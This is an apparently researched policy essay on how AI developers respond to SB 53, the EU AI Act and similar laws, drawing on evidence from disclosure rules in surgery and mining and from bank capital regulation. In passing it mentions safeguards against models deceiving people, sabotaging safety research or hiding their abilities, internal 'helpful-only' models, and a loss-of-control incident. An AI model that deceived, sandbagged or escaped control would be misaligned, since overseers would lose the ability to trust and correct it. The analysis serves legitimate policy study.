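The first public test of the duty to comply came within weeks. In early February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was the first model to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that at that level the framework required safeguards to keep a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI disputed this, and Nolan (2026) reported both sides in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*.

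OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only when high cyber ability came with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the safety report published with the model. OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in tests and that internal experts agreed, but it admitted that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and relied on proxies. The Midas Project responded that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led the world on benchmarks of autonomous work. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the relevant documents did not look ambiguous.

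The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no outcome is publicly known. If the case went to court, SB 53 would excuse a misleading statement by OpenAI that was reasonable and made in good faith, but it has no such exception for failing to follow a framework. The court would therefore have to decide what OpenAI's framework required.

The allegation shows that the law gave outsiders something to hold OpenAI to, and that the company felt it had to answer. It also shows how much an unclear sentence can protect a company. In late May, OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework* as its official framework under SB 53. It contains no clause like the disputed one. It is unknown whether the dispute influenced this, but a watchdog would find it much harder to base the same allegation on the new document.

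### Which releases need a report?

A developer can also avoid publishing a safety report by arguing that a release doesn't need one, as happened before SB 53 existed. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an "experimental" model and published a safety document about three weeks later. In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying that it was not a frontier model.

SB 53 narrows the first argument. It exempts models that a developer shares mainly for development or evaluation. This exemption probably covers the anonymous variants that Meta tested on Chatbot Arena, but it does not seem to cover a product that the public can use for everyday work. OpenAI's argument is harder to check because SB 53 defines frontier models by their training compute, which only the developer knows.

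Updates create more room for disagreement. A developer must publish a new report when it releases a "substantially modified" version of a model, but its own framework describes how it decides which changes are substantial. For the EU, OpenAI reviews the reports on its most capable models every six months. It considers an update unnecessary if a model's abilities haven't materially changed, or if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. The new model would get its own report, but people might keep using the old model after its assessment is out of date.

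### Heart surgeons and mine owners

Other industries have had disclosure rules long enough for researchers to measure the rules' effects. In the early 1990s New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates after heart bypass surgery for individual hospitals and surgeons. In New York the death rate, adjusted for how ill the patients were, fell from 4.17% in 1989 to 2.45% in 1992.

Surgeons could have achieved some of that by choosing their patients. If a surgeon operates on 80 ordinary patients, who each have a 2% chance of dying, and 20 very ill patients, who each have a 10% chance, an average of 3.6 of the 100 die. If the surgeon turns away the very ill patients, the published death rate falls from 3.6% to 2%. But if those patients have a 15% chance of dying without surgery, expected deaths among all 100 rise to 4.6. The states adjusted their figures for illness, but a surgeon can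 often see frailty that the records don't capture.

In a 2003 study, David Dranove, Daniel Kessler, Mark McClellan and Mark Satterthwaite looked beyond the published rates. They used records from 1987 to 1994 on older patients insured by Medicare, the American public health programme, and compared changes in the two states with changes elsewhere. Because hospitals can choose which patients to operate on, they followed everyone admitted with a heart attack, a group hospitals can't select, as well as the patients who had surgery.

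After the states began publishing, bypass patients there became healthier relative to those in other states. Their hospital costs in the year before surgery, a measure of earlier illness, fell by roughly 4 to 5%. The share of heart attack patients who had a bypass within a year rose by somewhat less than one percentage point, and the extra operations went to healthier patients. Hospitals and patients were also better matched, but on the whole treatment cost more and outcomes got worse, especially for sicker patients.

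Eric Peterson and colleagues reached a different conclusion. They reported in 1998 that deaths among New York's Medicare bypass patients had fallen by 33% between 1987 and 1992, compared with 19% nationally, and they found no sign that surgeons were driving high-risk patients out of the state. But Dranove's study is the better test of whether publication helped patients as a whole, because it included people who might have been refused surgery, while Peterson's measured outcomes only for those who had it. Dranove's study covered only the first few years, so surgeons and hospitals may have done better later.

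Disclosure worked better in American mines. From 2010, companies that report to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial regulator, had to include their mines' safety records in their financial reports. The records were already public on a government website, so the rule mostly made them more visible to investors. Hans Christensen and colleagues compared the affected mines with mines under other ownership, before and after the change. Safety citations fell by 11% and injuries by 13% relative to the others, while output per worker fell by about 0.9%. Mine operators report injuries themselves, so some of the fall in injuries could be under-reporting. But government inspectors issue the citations, and the lower output per worker suggests the mines were spending time on safety.

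Mine owners had to publish specific figures in a standard form, partly based on other people's inspections, and they couldn't choose which miners to count. Surgeons could influence which patients were counted in their figures. AI developers have more freedom than either, because they choose the thresholds, the wording and, to some extent, which releases to report on.

### The case for "trust but verify"

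*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, describes the freedom the law gives developers as legislators' response to a dilemma. If governments act too early, they may lock in rules that don't work, but if they wait for good evidence, the public may come to serious harm first. SB 53 relies on companies, which have most of the expertise, to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence for them. Public bodies then check the companies' claims, and what they learn can inform stricter rules later. The approach comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025).

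On this view, a weak framework is still useful if it reveals what a company is and isn't willing to do. OpenAI's clause on autonomy might have stayed unclear for years if nobody had needed to comply with it. But the argument depends on checking compliance, which is the less developed part of SB 53. The law requires no outside audit. The state keeps developers' reports on incidents and internal use confidential, and from January 2027 it will publish only anonymised incident totals.

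Employees may be the best source of evidence that a company is breaking its framework. SB 53 protects those who report violations to the Attorney General and requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal channel. But these protections cover only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

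Singer and colleagues see SB 53 as a first step and want California to build up independent evaluation and make sure the state hears about serious incidents. Anthropic has moved further, supporting the state transparency laws in its June 2026 *Policy on the AI Exponential* but calling transparency alone "no longer sufficient".

The Carnegie report says that early choices, including how detailed frameworks should be, will shape California's approach for years. More detail makes a breach easier to prove, which raises q in the calculation above. But if the state requires detail without strictness, a developer may respond by making fewer promises and choosing ones that are easier to keep. Details also go out of date. Anthropic reports that its models now pass most of the quick biology tests it can run, so a framework that relied on those tests would no longer distinguish a dangerous model from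 a knowledgeable one.

The state could let developers choose their own tests and still require each framework to specify which safeguards apply when a model reaches a threshold, and who decides whether it has. The compliance audits in Illinois will make this more urgent, because an auditor can check very little about a promise to apply safeguards "as appropriate".

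## Do developers leave, delay or seek a friendlier rule-maker?

Besides rewording its safety framework, which leaves it subject to the same law, a developer can try to change which law applies. It can move its headquarters or training elsewhere, withhold or delay a release in one market, limit a model to its own staff, or lobby for weaker rules or a more sympathetic regulator. Industry has mostly warned about relocation, but the best evidence is about delayed releases.

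### Customers are harder to move than chips

There is no well-documented case of a frontier developer moving its headquarters or its training to escape an AI safety law. But OpenAI has warned that "regulatory arbitrage" will drive AI development to places with little oversight, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a critique of the idea that countries must give up safety rules to win an AI race. The paper also quotes industry testimony predicting a "brain drain" of founders and firms to the United States, Dubai and elsewhere.

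How much a developer gains by moving depends on what triggers the rule. Suppose complying costs $20 million a year. If the rule applies to models trained in a country, the developer can rent chips abroad and keep all its customers. If that adds 5% to a training budget of $200 million, the move costs $10 million. If the rule applies to models sold in the country, the developer can escape it only by giving up the market. If that market earns it $400 million a year, compliance would have to cost twenty times as much before the developer would save money by leaving. A small country has much less leverage, because a developer earning $15 million there would leave rather than spend $20 million on compliance.

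The main laws therefore mostly apply according to where a developer's customers are. The EU AI Act covers companies that place a model on the EU market, wherever they are based, and under its recitals they must have a copyright policy even if they trained the model abroad. SB 53 defines a frontier developer by the compute it has used, without mentioning where the company is based or where it trains. A company that moved from San Francisco to Texas but kept its Californian customers would probably still be covered.

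But a rule about sales can't stop harm from crossing borders. If a developer leaves the European market, the regulator loses its leverage over that developer, while much of the danger remains. The model can still help someone elsewhere attack a European hospital, and Europeans can still download any weights the developer publishes.

### Will the laxest rule spread, or the strictest?

One prediction is that developers will move to the most permissive country and other governments will loosen their laws to compete. For this to happen, moving must cost less than complying, and developers must be able to keep serving customers in the country they leave, as banks have sometimes done. Governments must also want to host developers badly enough to give up some protection. Lancieri stresses in *AI regulation* that countries as well as companies act strategically in this competition.

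The opposite prediction is the "Brussels effect", a term the legal scholar Anu Bradford introduced in 2012 for the way EU rules become global standards. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) distinguishes a de facto effect, in which companies follow EU rules outside the EU without being required to, from a de jure effect, in which other governments adopt similar laws. Bradford's conditions for the effect include a large market, officials able to enforce strict rules, and customers who can't easily move. Making a separate product for the strict market must also be impractical or expensive.

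A simple calculation shows why that last condition matters. Let P be a developer's profit from the strict market before any compliance costs, and c the cost of complying there. Let v be the cost of making a separate version for that market, and g the extra cost of following the rule everywhere else. The developer stays if

P > c + the smaller of v and g

and the rule spreads if g is also smaller than v. Suppose P is $400 million and c is $20 million. If the rule requires safety tests before release, the results describe the same model in every country, so g might be $1 million, whereas training a second model might cost $100 million. The developer will then test one model and sell it everywhere. But if the rule requires a phone maker to open its features to rivals, g could be $1 billion in lost profit, while a European version without those features might cost $10 million. That rule won't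 spread.

The early evidence fits this pattern. OpenAI wrote one framework to meet its legal duties in both California and the EU. New York and Illinois have copied California's thresholds instead of setting looser ones. However, these rules are fairly cheap to follow and partly require what companies already did, so their spread is weak evidence of how a demanding rule would fare.

### Delayed releases in Europe

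GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (June 2026) is the most thorough count of withheld models. It covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11% of these releases in the EU and 7% in the UK, relative to the United States. Meta had the highest rates, at about 26% in the EU and 15% in the UK.

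These percentages amount to about 41 releases in the EU and 26 in the UK. The total is close to the 68 cases whose causes GovAI assessed, so a model missing from both markets apparently counts twice. GovAI used public sources to judge the most likely main reason for each case. It attributed 56 cases to regulation and nine to other causes, including shortages of computing power, limited language support and products that weren't ready.

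GovAI calls these attributions tentative and did not require regulation to be the only cause. Public sources often repeat the company's own explanation, and a company that wants a law relaxed has a reason to blame it. Even so, GovAI would have to be wrong about 22 of the 56 cases before regulation stopped being the main cause of most delays.

Data protection law was the main barrier, especially where companies had trained models on personal data. Models that handle images, audio or live video faced more obstacles than text models. In 2024, Meta kept the multimodal version of its Llama model out of the EU, citing the "unpredictable" nature of European regulation. ITPro's *Meta won't release multimodal AI models in Europe* reported that the company still planned to release the model in the UK, which has similar data protection law. GovAI thinks the difference is probably due to stricter enforcement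 in the EU and slower guidance on how the law applies to language models. If so, a regulator could reduce delays by explaining its rules sooner, without weakening them.

The delays rarely kept Europeans from the most capable model. The main exception was Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, which ranked highest on Epoch AI's capabilities index when it came out. Its web app reached the EU 71 days late, although European programmers could use the model through Anthropic's API from the first day. People in the UK never had to wait for the top-ranked model.

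GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed or blocked any release. Delays became less common over time, and between January and May 2026 the four companies withheld no publicly released model from either market, but they limited some models, including Claude Mythos, to selected organisations. US export controls led Anthropic to temporarily withdraw Mythos and its widely available Fable model. GovAI then suggested that American national security policy may now restrict European access more than European regulation does.

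The finding about the AI Act covers a period when breaking its rules for general-purpose models carried little risk. Those rules took effect in August 2025, so they applied for only the last ten months of the data. The EU's AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Figueiredo (2026) reports in *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* that the researchers warned enforcement could create barriers later.

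The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after gaining its powers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, calls the earlier supervision very cooperative. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the European Commission had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents. GovAI's data end too early to show any effect of enforcement on releases.

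Other companies have withheld AI products because of other laws. In June 2026 Apple said it would not bring its new Siri AI to iPhones and iPads in the EU, and gave no date for a later release. *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe* (Stan, 2026) reports that Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law for the largest platforms, and said regulators had rejected every proposal it made. This is only Apple's account of the negotiation. Withholding a product also puts pressure on the regulator, because customers notice what they are missing.

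Such pressure can change the law. Markeviciute notes in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* that the European Parliament is considering a "Digital Omnibus" that would make data rules easier for AI developers to work with. John Lidiard, a GovAI researcher, wants policymakers to take delays into account when they design AI rules. That is reasonable, but delays have to be weighed against a rule's benefits and don't prove that the rule failed. If a company withholds a service because it can't lawfully use people's photographs, the law may be protecting those people as intended.

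### Who signed the code of practice?

The EU's Code of Practice let developers show publicly whether they accepted the AI Act's approach. Signatories can demonstrate compliance by following the code, which means less paperwork and more legal certainty, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Developers that refuse to sign must still obey the Act and prove their compliance another way.

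Euronews (2025) reported on 1 August 2025 that about 26 companies were among the first to sign the code. A later version of the Commission's list names 21, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. It adds that xAI, the developer of Grok, signed only the chapter on safety and security. TechInformed reported that xAI criticised the rest of the code for "overreach" and that no Chinese company was on the first list.

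Meta refused to sign any of the code. In July 2025, its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Euronews, 2025). By refusing, Meta avoided any obligations that the Act doesn't impose, but it gained little else, because the AI Office can demand equivalent evidence for the rest anyway.

Meta had also withheld more of its releases from Europe than the other three companies in GovAI's study. The two decisions may not be part of one strategy, because GovAI traced most of the delays to data protection law, while the code concerns the AI Act, and some of Meta's delays came before the code existed.

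### Keeping the strongest model in-house

A developer can also use a model internally without releasing it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains why this matters for safety. Companies often run "helpful-only" versions internally that comply with any request. They may also let a model change the company's code or launch training runs, which a customer's chatbot couldn't do. Only the developer sees what an internal model does, so users, journalists and rival companies can't spot its problems as they can with a released model.

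SB 53 partly covers internal use. Besides sending the state its summaries, a large developer must describe how it manages risks from internal use and how it reviews its safeguards before deciding to use a model "extensively" inside the company. Kwon and Casper point out that the law doesn't define "extensively", and that the state gets no underlying test data and can't independently check the summaries. New York's registration duty will identify the developers but not the models they use internally.

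It is unclear whether the EU Act applies to internal use (Pistillo, 2025, *Internal deployment in the AI Act*). The Act covers any company that puts an AI system into service, including for its own use in the EU. Under its recitals, a model built into such a system should count as being on the market. The recitals make an exception for purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product for others and don't affect people's rights, but systemic-risk models should always meet their obligations. The Act also exempts models and systems developed and used only for scientific research, as well as research done before release. A developer that uses a model to design its next one might claim both research exemptions. It might also argue that it uses the model only outside the EU, for example in California.

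The dispute matters in practice because an internal research model had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face breach, according to OpenAI's technical report as described by Andrš (2026) in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*. Andrš argues that companies can't assume their unreleased models fall outside the Act.

None of this shows that developers keep models in-house to avoid regulation. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it in March 2023, before any of these laws existed. Pistillo lists Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as later models that staff apparently used before release. Developers have good commercial reasons to test a model on their own work first. Keeping it in-house longer means giving up sales, which would cost far more than a transparency report.

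If a developer's best model became more valuable for research than for sale, the developer might hold it back to stay ahead of competitors. A duty that begins at release would then start late or never, even though the developer hadn't set out to avoid it.

### How SB 53 became narrower

Pressing for a weaker law can cost a developer less than any of these moves, and a weaker law benefits every company it covers. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists the changes made after the bill first passed the committee by ten votes to none, and says they were meant to address opponents' concerns.

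| | Earlier bill | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue that makes a developer "large" | $100 million | $500 million |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Independent audits | From 2030 | None |
| Risk assessments of internal use | Published | Confidential summaries to the state |
| Critical safety incidents | Some categories did not require actual harm | Most categories require actual harm |
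| Whistleblower protection | Included contractors | Excludes contractors |
| False or misleading statements | No exception for good faith | Exception if reasonable and in good faith |

The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, which represent technology companies, opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce and two other industry groups opposed it unless legislators amended it further. Encode and other advocacy groups sponsored it, and Anthropic supported it. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

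The change to the definition of an incident probably mattered most. An earlier definition counted loss of control even when no one was injured, so it might have covered the Hugging Face breach if at least one of the models was above the compute threshold.

Some of the other changes are easier to defend. A higher revenue threshold spares medium-sized companies, and an exception for honest mistakes makes developers less afraid to publish. Even the lower fine has an advantage, because a $10 million fine would have led the developer in the earlier example to promise less. It would have lowered the cut-off for the $2 million promise from 33% to 13%.

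Regulatory capture occurs when an industry turns regulation to its own benefit at the public's expense. Wei, Ezell and colleagues acknowledge in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* that industry participation is important to policymaking but can also lead to capture. The history of SB 53 may include both, but companies' technical expertise doesn't explain why the public should no longer see assessments of internal use.

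### The case for one national rule

Companies that dislike state laws can also ask Congress to override them. The Trump administration's March 2026 framework for AI legislation asks Congress to override state AI laws that impose undue burdens. States would keep their authority over children's safety, the siting of data centres and their own purchases of AI tools. Congress had already dropped such an override twice, first from a budget bill and then from the annual defence bill, according to the newsletter article *Becoming Ungovernable*. Trade groups whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI praised the framework, though a company doesn't necessarily agree with everything its trade group supports.

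Supporters of an override argue that because developers usually release the same model nationwide, the strictest of fifty states would in effect set the rule for people who never voted for its legislature. They say small companies would suffer most because they can't afford lawyers to track every state's rules. They also say that biological weapons and foreign hackers are national problems that federal agencies have the classified knowledge to assess, and that conflicting rules would slow American companies in their competition with China.

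California accepts part of this reasoning. SB 53 overrides local rules on frontier models, and it lets officials accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard in place of the state's own incident-reporting rules.

State laws conflict only modestly so far, because their thresholds match and a developer can meet all their incident deadlines by following the shortest one. But Illinois has added audits, and the burden on developers will grow if other states each add a different requirement.

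The argument for uniformity supports replacing the state laws with a federal one that deals with the same risks. If Congress overrode the state laws before agreeing on a replacement, developers would escape their state duties without moving, withholding a product or redesigning a model. Congress now looks less likely to do this. Democrats won both houses in November, helped by voters' concerns about AI and data centres, according to a Financial Times report summarised by Uuk.

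## What happened when banks adapted to their regulators?

Banks have been adapting to regulation for far longer than AI developers have, and their adaptation is easier to measure. Every loan has a size, a borrower and a date, and banks eventually learn whether the borrower will repay. Economists have used these records to measure how banks respond to regulation, while accounts of how AI developers will respond are still mostly predictions.

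### Capital and risk weights

A bank pays for its loans mostly with borrowed money, including its customers' deposits. The rest is capital, which belongs to the shareholders. When borrowers default, capital absorbs the losses first, so a bank with more capital can survive more defaults. Shareholders usually prefer less capital, because governments insure deposits and sometimes rescue large banks, which lets shareholders keep the profits from risky lending while other people bear part of the losses. Regulators therefore set a minimum level of capital that banks must hold.

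The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors, agrees on international banking standards that its members write into law. Its 1988 agreement, Basel I, set banks' minimum capital at 8% of risk-weighted assets. A loan to a company had a risk weight of 100%, so a bank needed $8 million of capital for $100 million of such loans. A home mortgage had a weight of 50%, so $100 million of mortgages needed only $4 million. The weight is a proxy for risk, as training compute is in the AI laws.

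Most of these rules are meant to keep individual banks safe. Macroprudential policy is meant to keep the whole financial system stable, for example by requiring banks to hold more capital during a lending boom, or by requiring more capital from banks whose failure would bring down others.

Rules can require banks to hold very different amounts of capital against the same risk. Suppose two banks each finance $100 million of identical company loans. The first keeps the loans on its own books and holds $8 million of capital against them. The second sets up a separate company to own the loans and guarantees that company's debts. Under American rules adopted in 2004, some guarantees required only a tenth as much capital, which here would be $0.8 million. If the loans lose 5% of their value, each bank loses $5 million. The first bank's $8 million covers the loss, but the second must take $4.2 million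 from the capital that protects its other business.

### Loans that left only on paper

Many large banks did what the second bank does. Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez (2013), in *Securitization without risk transfer*, studied the banks' separate companies, known as conduits. A conduit bought mortgages, company loans and other assets that would take three to five years to pay off, and funded them with debt due within about a month. It therefore had to keep finding new lenders, and the bank behind it promised to repay the old ones if it found none.

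Regulators distinguished between two main kinds of guarantee. Under a credit guarantee, the bank paid whatever happened to the assets, so it needed as much capital as if it owned them. Under a liquidity guarantee, the bank paid only if the assets were not in default. Regulators treated this as cover for a temporary shortage of cash, and before 2004 American banks needed no capital for it. But banks defined default so narrowly that a conduit's debts would almost always fall due before its assets counted as in default, so the liquidity guarantee covered nearly the same losses as the credit guarantee.

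Acharya and colleagues estimated that holding the full $8 million of capital against $100 million of assets would have cost a bank about $400,000 a year more than borrowing the same amount. The few banks that disclosed their income from conduits earned about $100,000 a year per $100 million of assets, so the business would have lost money under normal capital requirements.

Conduit debt doubled from $650 billion in January 2004 to $1.3 trillion in July 2007. The study compared 126 large American and European banks between 2000 and 2006 to test whether capital rules were a reason. Banks with less equity relative to their total assets sponsored more conduits with liquidity guarantees, but not more with credit guarantees, which did not lower their capital requirements. Spain and Portugal required full capital for both kinds of guarantee, and their banks sponsored no conduits. The timing also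 fits. Growth paused in 2001, when the American accounting standards board began reviewing such vehicles after the energy company Enron collapsed, and resumed in late 2004, after bank regulators confirmed the low capital requirement.

In August 2007, worried lenders stopped renewing their loans to conduits, and the banks had to honour their guarantees. Every lender with a liquidity guarantee got its money back. Acharya and colleagues estimate that commercial banks lost between $68 billion and $204 billion. Nobody published how much value the assets actually lost, so the estimate assumes a loss of 5% to 15%.

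This was avoidance, and regulators had explicitly permitted it. Their main measure, the ratio of capital to risk-weighted assets, also gave little warning. Between 2000 and 2006, the total assets of the banks in the study grew from 1.8 to 2.2 times their risk-weighted assets. If a bank had reported a steady capital ratio of 8% throughout, its capital would have fallen from 4.4% to 3.6% of its total assets.

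### When banks grade their own borrowers

Basel I grouped loans into broad categories, so a bank needed as much capital for a loan to a strong company as for a loan to a weak one. This discouraged safe lending. Basel II, which Germany introduced in 2007, let banks estimate the risk of each loan with their own models and required more capital for riskier loans. Supervisors had to approve each model before a bank could use it.

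*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) tested banks' estimates of default risk with loan records from the German central bank. Banks moved their loans to the new system one portfolio at a time, as supervisors approved their models. For several years, two banks could lend to the same firm and both estimate its probability of defaulting within a year, although only one bank's estimate affected that bank's capital requirement. The estimates that affected capital requirements were 22% to 29% lower than those that didn't. For a typical borrower, that reduced the capital requirement by about 12.5% to 17.5%.

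Both estimates concern the same firm in the same year, so an unexpected recession can't explain this gap. The banks also charged similar or higher interest on the loans whose risk they understated, which suggests that they knew the real risk. The gap was widest where it saved the most capital, including at banks with little to spare.

None of this required anyone to falsify a figure. Behn and colleagues found that the problem was in the default estimates for new loans; banks did not lower their estimates for existing borrowers when a portfolio moved to the new system. In 2010, the estimates understated actual defaults by about one percentage point more for loans made in the year after the reform than for loans made in the year before it. Some of what a banker knows about a borrower is an impression that no supervisor can check, and the new system gave banks less reason to record unfavourable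 impressions. AI developers have similar room for judgement when they decide how to test a model or measure how fast their research is going.

If the regulator had used actual default rates instead of the banks' estimates, the capital requirement for these loans would have been €34.7 billion, or 76%, higher. Some of that shortfall may come from honest forecasting errors, so the comparison of two banks lending to the same firm is a better measure of adaptation. It gives a much smaller number.

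Supervisory approval did not prevent the understatement. Many banks had more than 100 models with thousands of parameters, far more than a supervisor could check in detail. The system was so expensive to run that only the largest banks adopted it. Those banks increased their lending by about 9% relative to banks that kept the older rules. Rules that reward elaborate in-house testing could similarly put smaller AI companies at a disadvantage.

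### Lending by foreign branches

The best estimate of leakage comes from Britain. From 1998 to 2007 the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then the British regulator, set a separate minimum capital ratio, ranging from 8% to 23%, for each British bank and each British subsidiary of a foreign bank. A foreign bank's branch, unlike a subsidiary, is legally part of its parent, so the regulator in the parent's home country set the branch's requirement, typically at 8%.

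Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek (2014), in *Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?*, compared 104 banks that the FSA regulated with 173 foreign branches. Banks with bad loans would have lent less anyway, so they had to rule out that the FSA had raised requirements for those banks. They point out that the FSA based its decisions mainly on how banks organised their management and reporting, and they found that loan losses did not predict its changes to requirements. They also used employment in 14 sectors to account for changes in demand for loans.

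When the FSA raised a bank's requirement by one percentage point, the growth of its lending to businesses fell by 5.7 to 8 percentage points. Banks met the higher ratio by lending less and showed no sign of raising more capital. Meanwhile, the branches lent more. For each 1% that higher requirements took off lending growth at comparable regulated banks, lending by branches grew by about 3%. But the average branch lent only £630 million, against £9.5 billion for the average regulated bank, so the part of the effect that leaked was about

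3 × (0.63 / 9.5) × (173 / 104) ≈ 0.33

Branches therefore undid about a third of the reduction in lending. Aiyar and colleagues consider this a lower bound, because companies could also borrow directly from abroad or sell bonds. They argue that branches were probably the main route, since a lender needs local knowledge to judge most business borrowers.

The branches already had offices and customers in Britain, so they could expand as soon as their competitors pulled back, without anyone having to move into or out of the country. If the leakage was close to the estimate, the policy still achieved two-thirds of its direct effect on lending.

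### Shrinking at the end of the year

After the 2008 crisis, the Basel Committee introduced a capital surcharge for global systemically important banks (G-SIBs), whose failure could threaten the world's financial system. Regulators calculate a score for each bank from 13 indicators it reports about its size and activity. Scores fall into bands, and moving up one band raises a bank's capital requirement by between 0.5% and 1% of its risk-weighted assets. The indicators describe the bank on the last day of its year, so it can lower its score by shrinking briefly in December, a practice regulators call window-dressing.

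December is also difficult to study, because markets slow down for the holidays and several other rules use year-end figures. To account for this, Naylor, Corrias and Welz (2024), in *Banks' window-dressing of the G-SIB framework*, compared banks near the edge of a band, which had most to gain from a slightly lower score, with banks further away. Their data covered 70 large banks from 2010 to 2022, and the surcharge took effect in 2016. The two groups behaved much alike before then, but afterwards the banks near an edge cut their derivatives at year-end by significantly more than the others.

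Naylor and colleagues attribute about €30 trillion of the yearly fall to the surcharge. That is about half of the total fall and 5% of the world market. These are notional amounts, the sums used to calculate payments under the contracts, and far less money is at risk. The derivatives indicator makes up less than 7% of a bank's score, so banks evidently thought even a small improvement was worth the trouble. The evidence was weaker for repos, which are short-term loans secured on bonds or shares.

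Window-dressing also affects which banks face the surcharge. Naylor and colleagues cite an estimate that between 2014 and 2020 up to 13 European banks had lower requirements than figures from other quarters would have produced, and that three of them escaped the G-SIB list. The Financial Services Forum, which represents the largest American banks, questions the evidence for window-dressing in *GSIB scores and window dressing*. Its members would have to report more often if regulators acted on that evidence.

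### The boundary problem

Economists would expect both the conduits and the growth of foreign branches. In *The Boundary Problem in Financial Regulation*, Goodhart (2008) observed that a rule strict enough to constrain firms puts them at a disadvantage to competitors just outside it, so business moves to those competitors. *The fundamental principles of financial regulation*, a report Goodhart co-wrote, adds that regulated firms set up affiliates outside the boundary to follow the business, as the banks did with conduits.

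In a crisis, frightened lenders move their money from the unprotected firms back to the protected ones. The unprotected firms must then sell assets quickly at low prices, which spreads the losses. A rule can therefore make the regulated banks safer in normal times and still make a crisis worse.

In the early 1970s much British property lending came from "fringe banks" outside the main controls. When property prices collapsed in 1973, the Bank of England felt it had to rescue the better ones, although it had not been regulating them. Parliament extended regulation to all banks in 1979. This history also counts against proposals to protect only a few "narrow banks" that hold very safe assets. Narrow banks can't pay much interest, so in good times many savers would go elsewhere, and a government would find it hard to let those savers lose their money.

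Whether leakage is harmful depends on the purpose of the rule. When foreign banks financed Canary Wharf, a huge office development in London, British regulators were relieved. Their aim was to keep British banks solvent, and the leakage helped because any losses would fall on foreign banks. The same leakage would have been harmful if their aim had been to prevent a property bubble.

The report suggests regulating any institution whose failure would seriously disrupt an important market, whatever its legal form, and letting others avoid regulation by staying small. Many funds would then stay just below the size limit. The report describes this as a good outcome because a small fund can fail without bringing down others, though it acknowledges that many small funds making the same bet could fail together. Similarly, it would be good for AI developers to keep their models just below a compute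 threshold if the smaller models were less dangerous.

### The case for simple rules

Andrew Haldane and Vasileios Madouros of the Bank of England argued in a 2012 speech, *The dog and the frisbee*, that bank regulation had become too complicated. The Basel agreements had grown from 30 pages in Basel I to 616 in Basel III, which followed the 2008 crisis. A dog can catch a frisbee without knowing physics, by running so that its angle of gaze stays roughly constant. Haldane and Madouros thought regulators facing an uncertain world should also prefer simple rules. A complicated formula fitted to a short record is likely to reflect chance events in it, and each extra parameter gives banks something else to adjust.

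They preferred the leverage ratio, which divides a bank's capital by its total assets, regardless of how risky those assets are. In a sample of about 100 large banks, it had distinguished the banks that later failed from the survivors better than the risk-weighted ratio. Behn and colleagues also concluded from their German results that simpler and more transparent rules would make the financial system more stable.

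But the leverage ratio may have predicted failure so well partly because most European regulators were not using it, which is also why the study of conduits used it to measure banks' real condition. If regulators made it the main requirement, Goodhart's law would apply to it too, and it would become a less reliable measure.

Before 2008, American banks had to pass a leverage test as well as the risk-weighted one, and they had already found a way to game it. After accounting rules changed in 2003, conduits generally counted towards a bank's total assets unless an outside investor bore most of their expected losses. Historical default rates were very low, so the expected loss was tiny. Banks sold investors notes to cover it, worth about 0.1% of the conduits' assets by one estimate, and left the conduits off their balance sheets. The banks still bore the risk of a severe loss. According to Acharya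 and colleagues, Citibank restructured two large conduits this way and kept less than $1 billion of conduit assets on its books.

A simple rule also ignores differences that matter. Suppose a bank must meet both the 8% risk-weighted minimum and Basel III's leverage minimum of 3% of total assets. It has $500 million to invest in company loans and in government bonds, which have a risk weight of zero.

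| Bonds | Company loans | Risk-weighted minimum | Leverage minimum | Capital needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $400m | $100m | $8m | $15m | $15m |
| $300m | $200m | $16m | $15m | $16m |
| $200m | $300m | $24m | $15m | $24m |

A bank in the first row can double its risky lending with only $1 million more capital, because the leverage minimum already requires $15 million. A bank in the second row needs the full $8 million to lend another $100 million to companies. A binding leverage ratio therefore encourages banks to take more risk. This is an argument for using it as a backstop, set low enough to bind only when something has gone wrong with the risk weights. American regulators gave this reason in November 2025 when they eased the leverage requirement for the largest banks.

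A second limit adds little protection if banks can get around both limits in the same way. Moving assets to a conduit improved both American ratios, because both depended on which assets counted as the bank's own.

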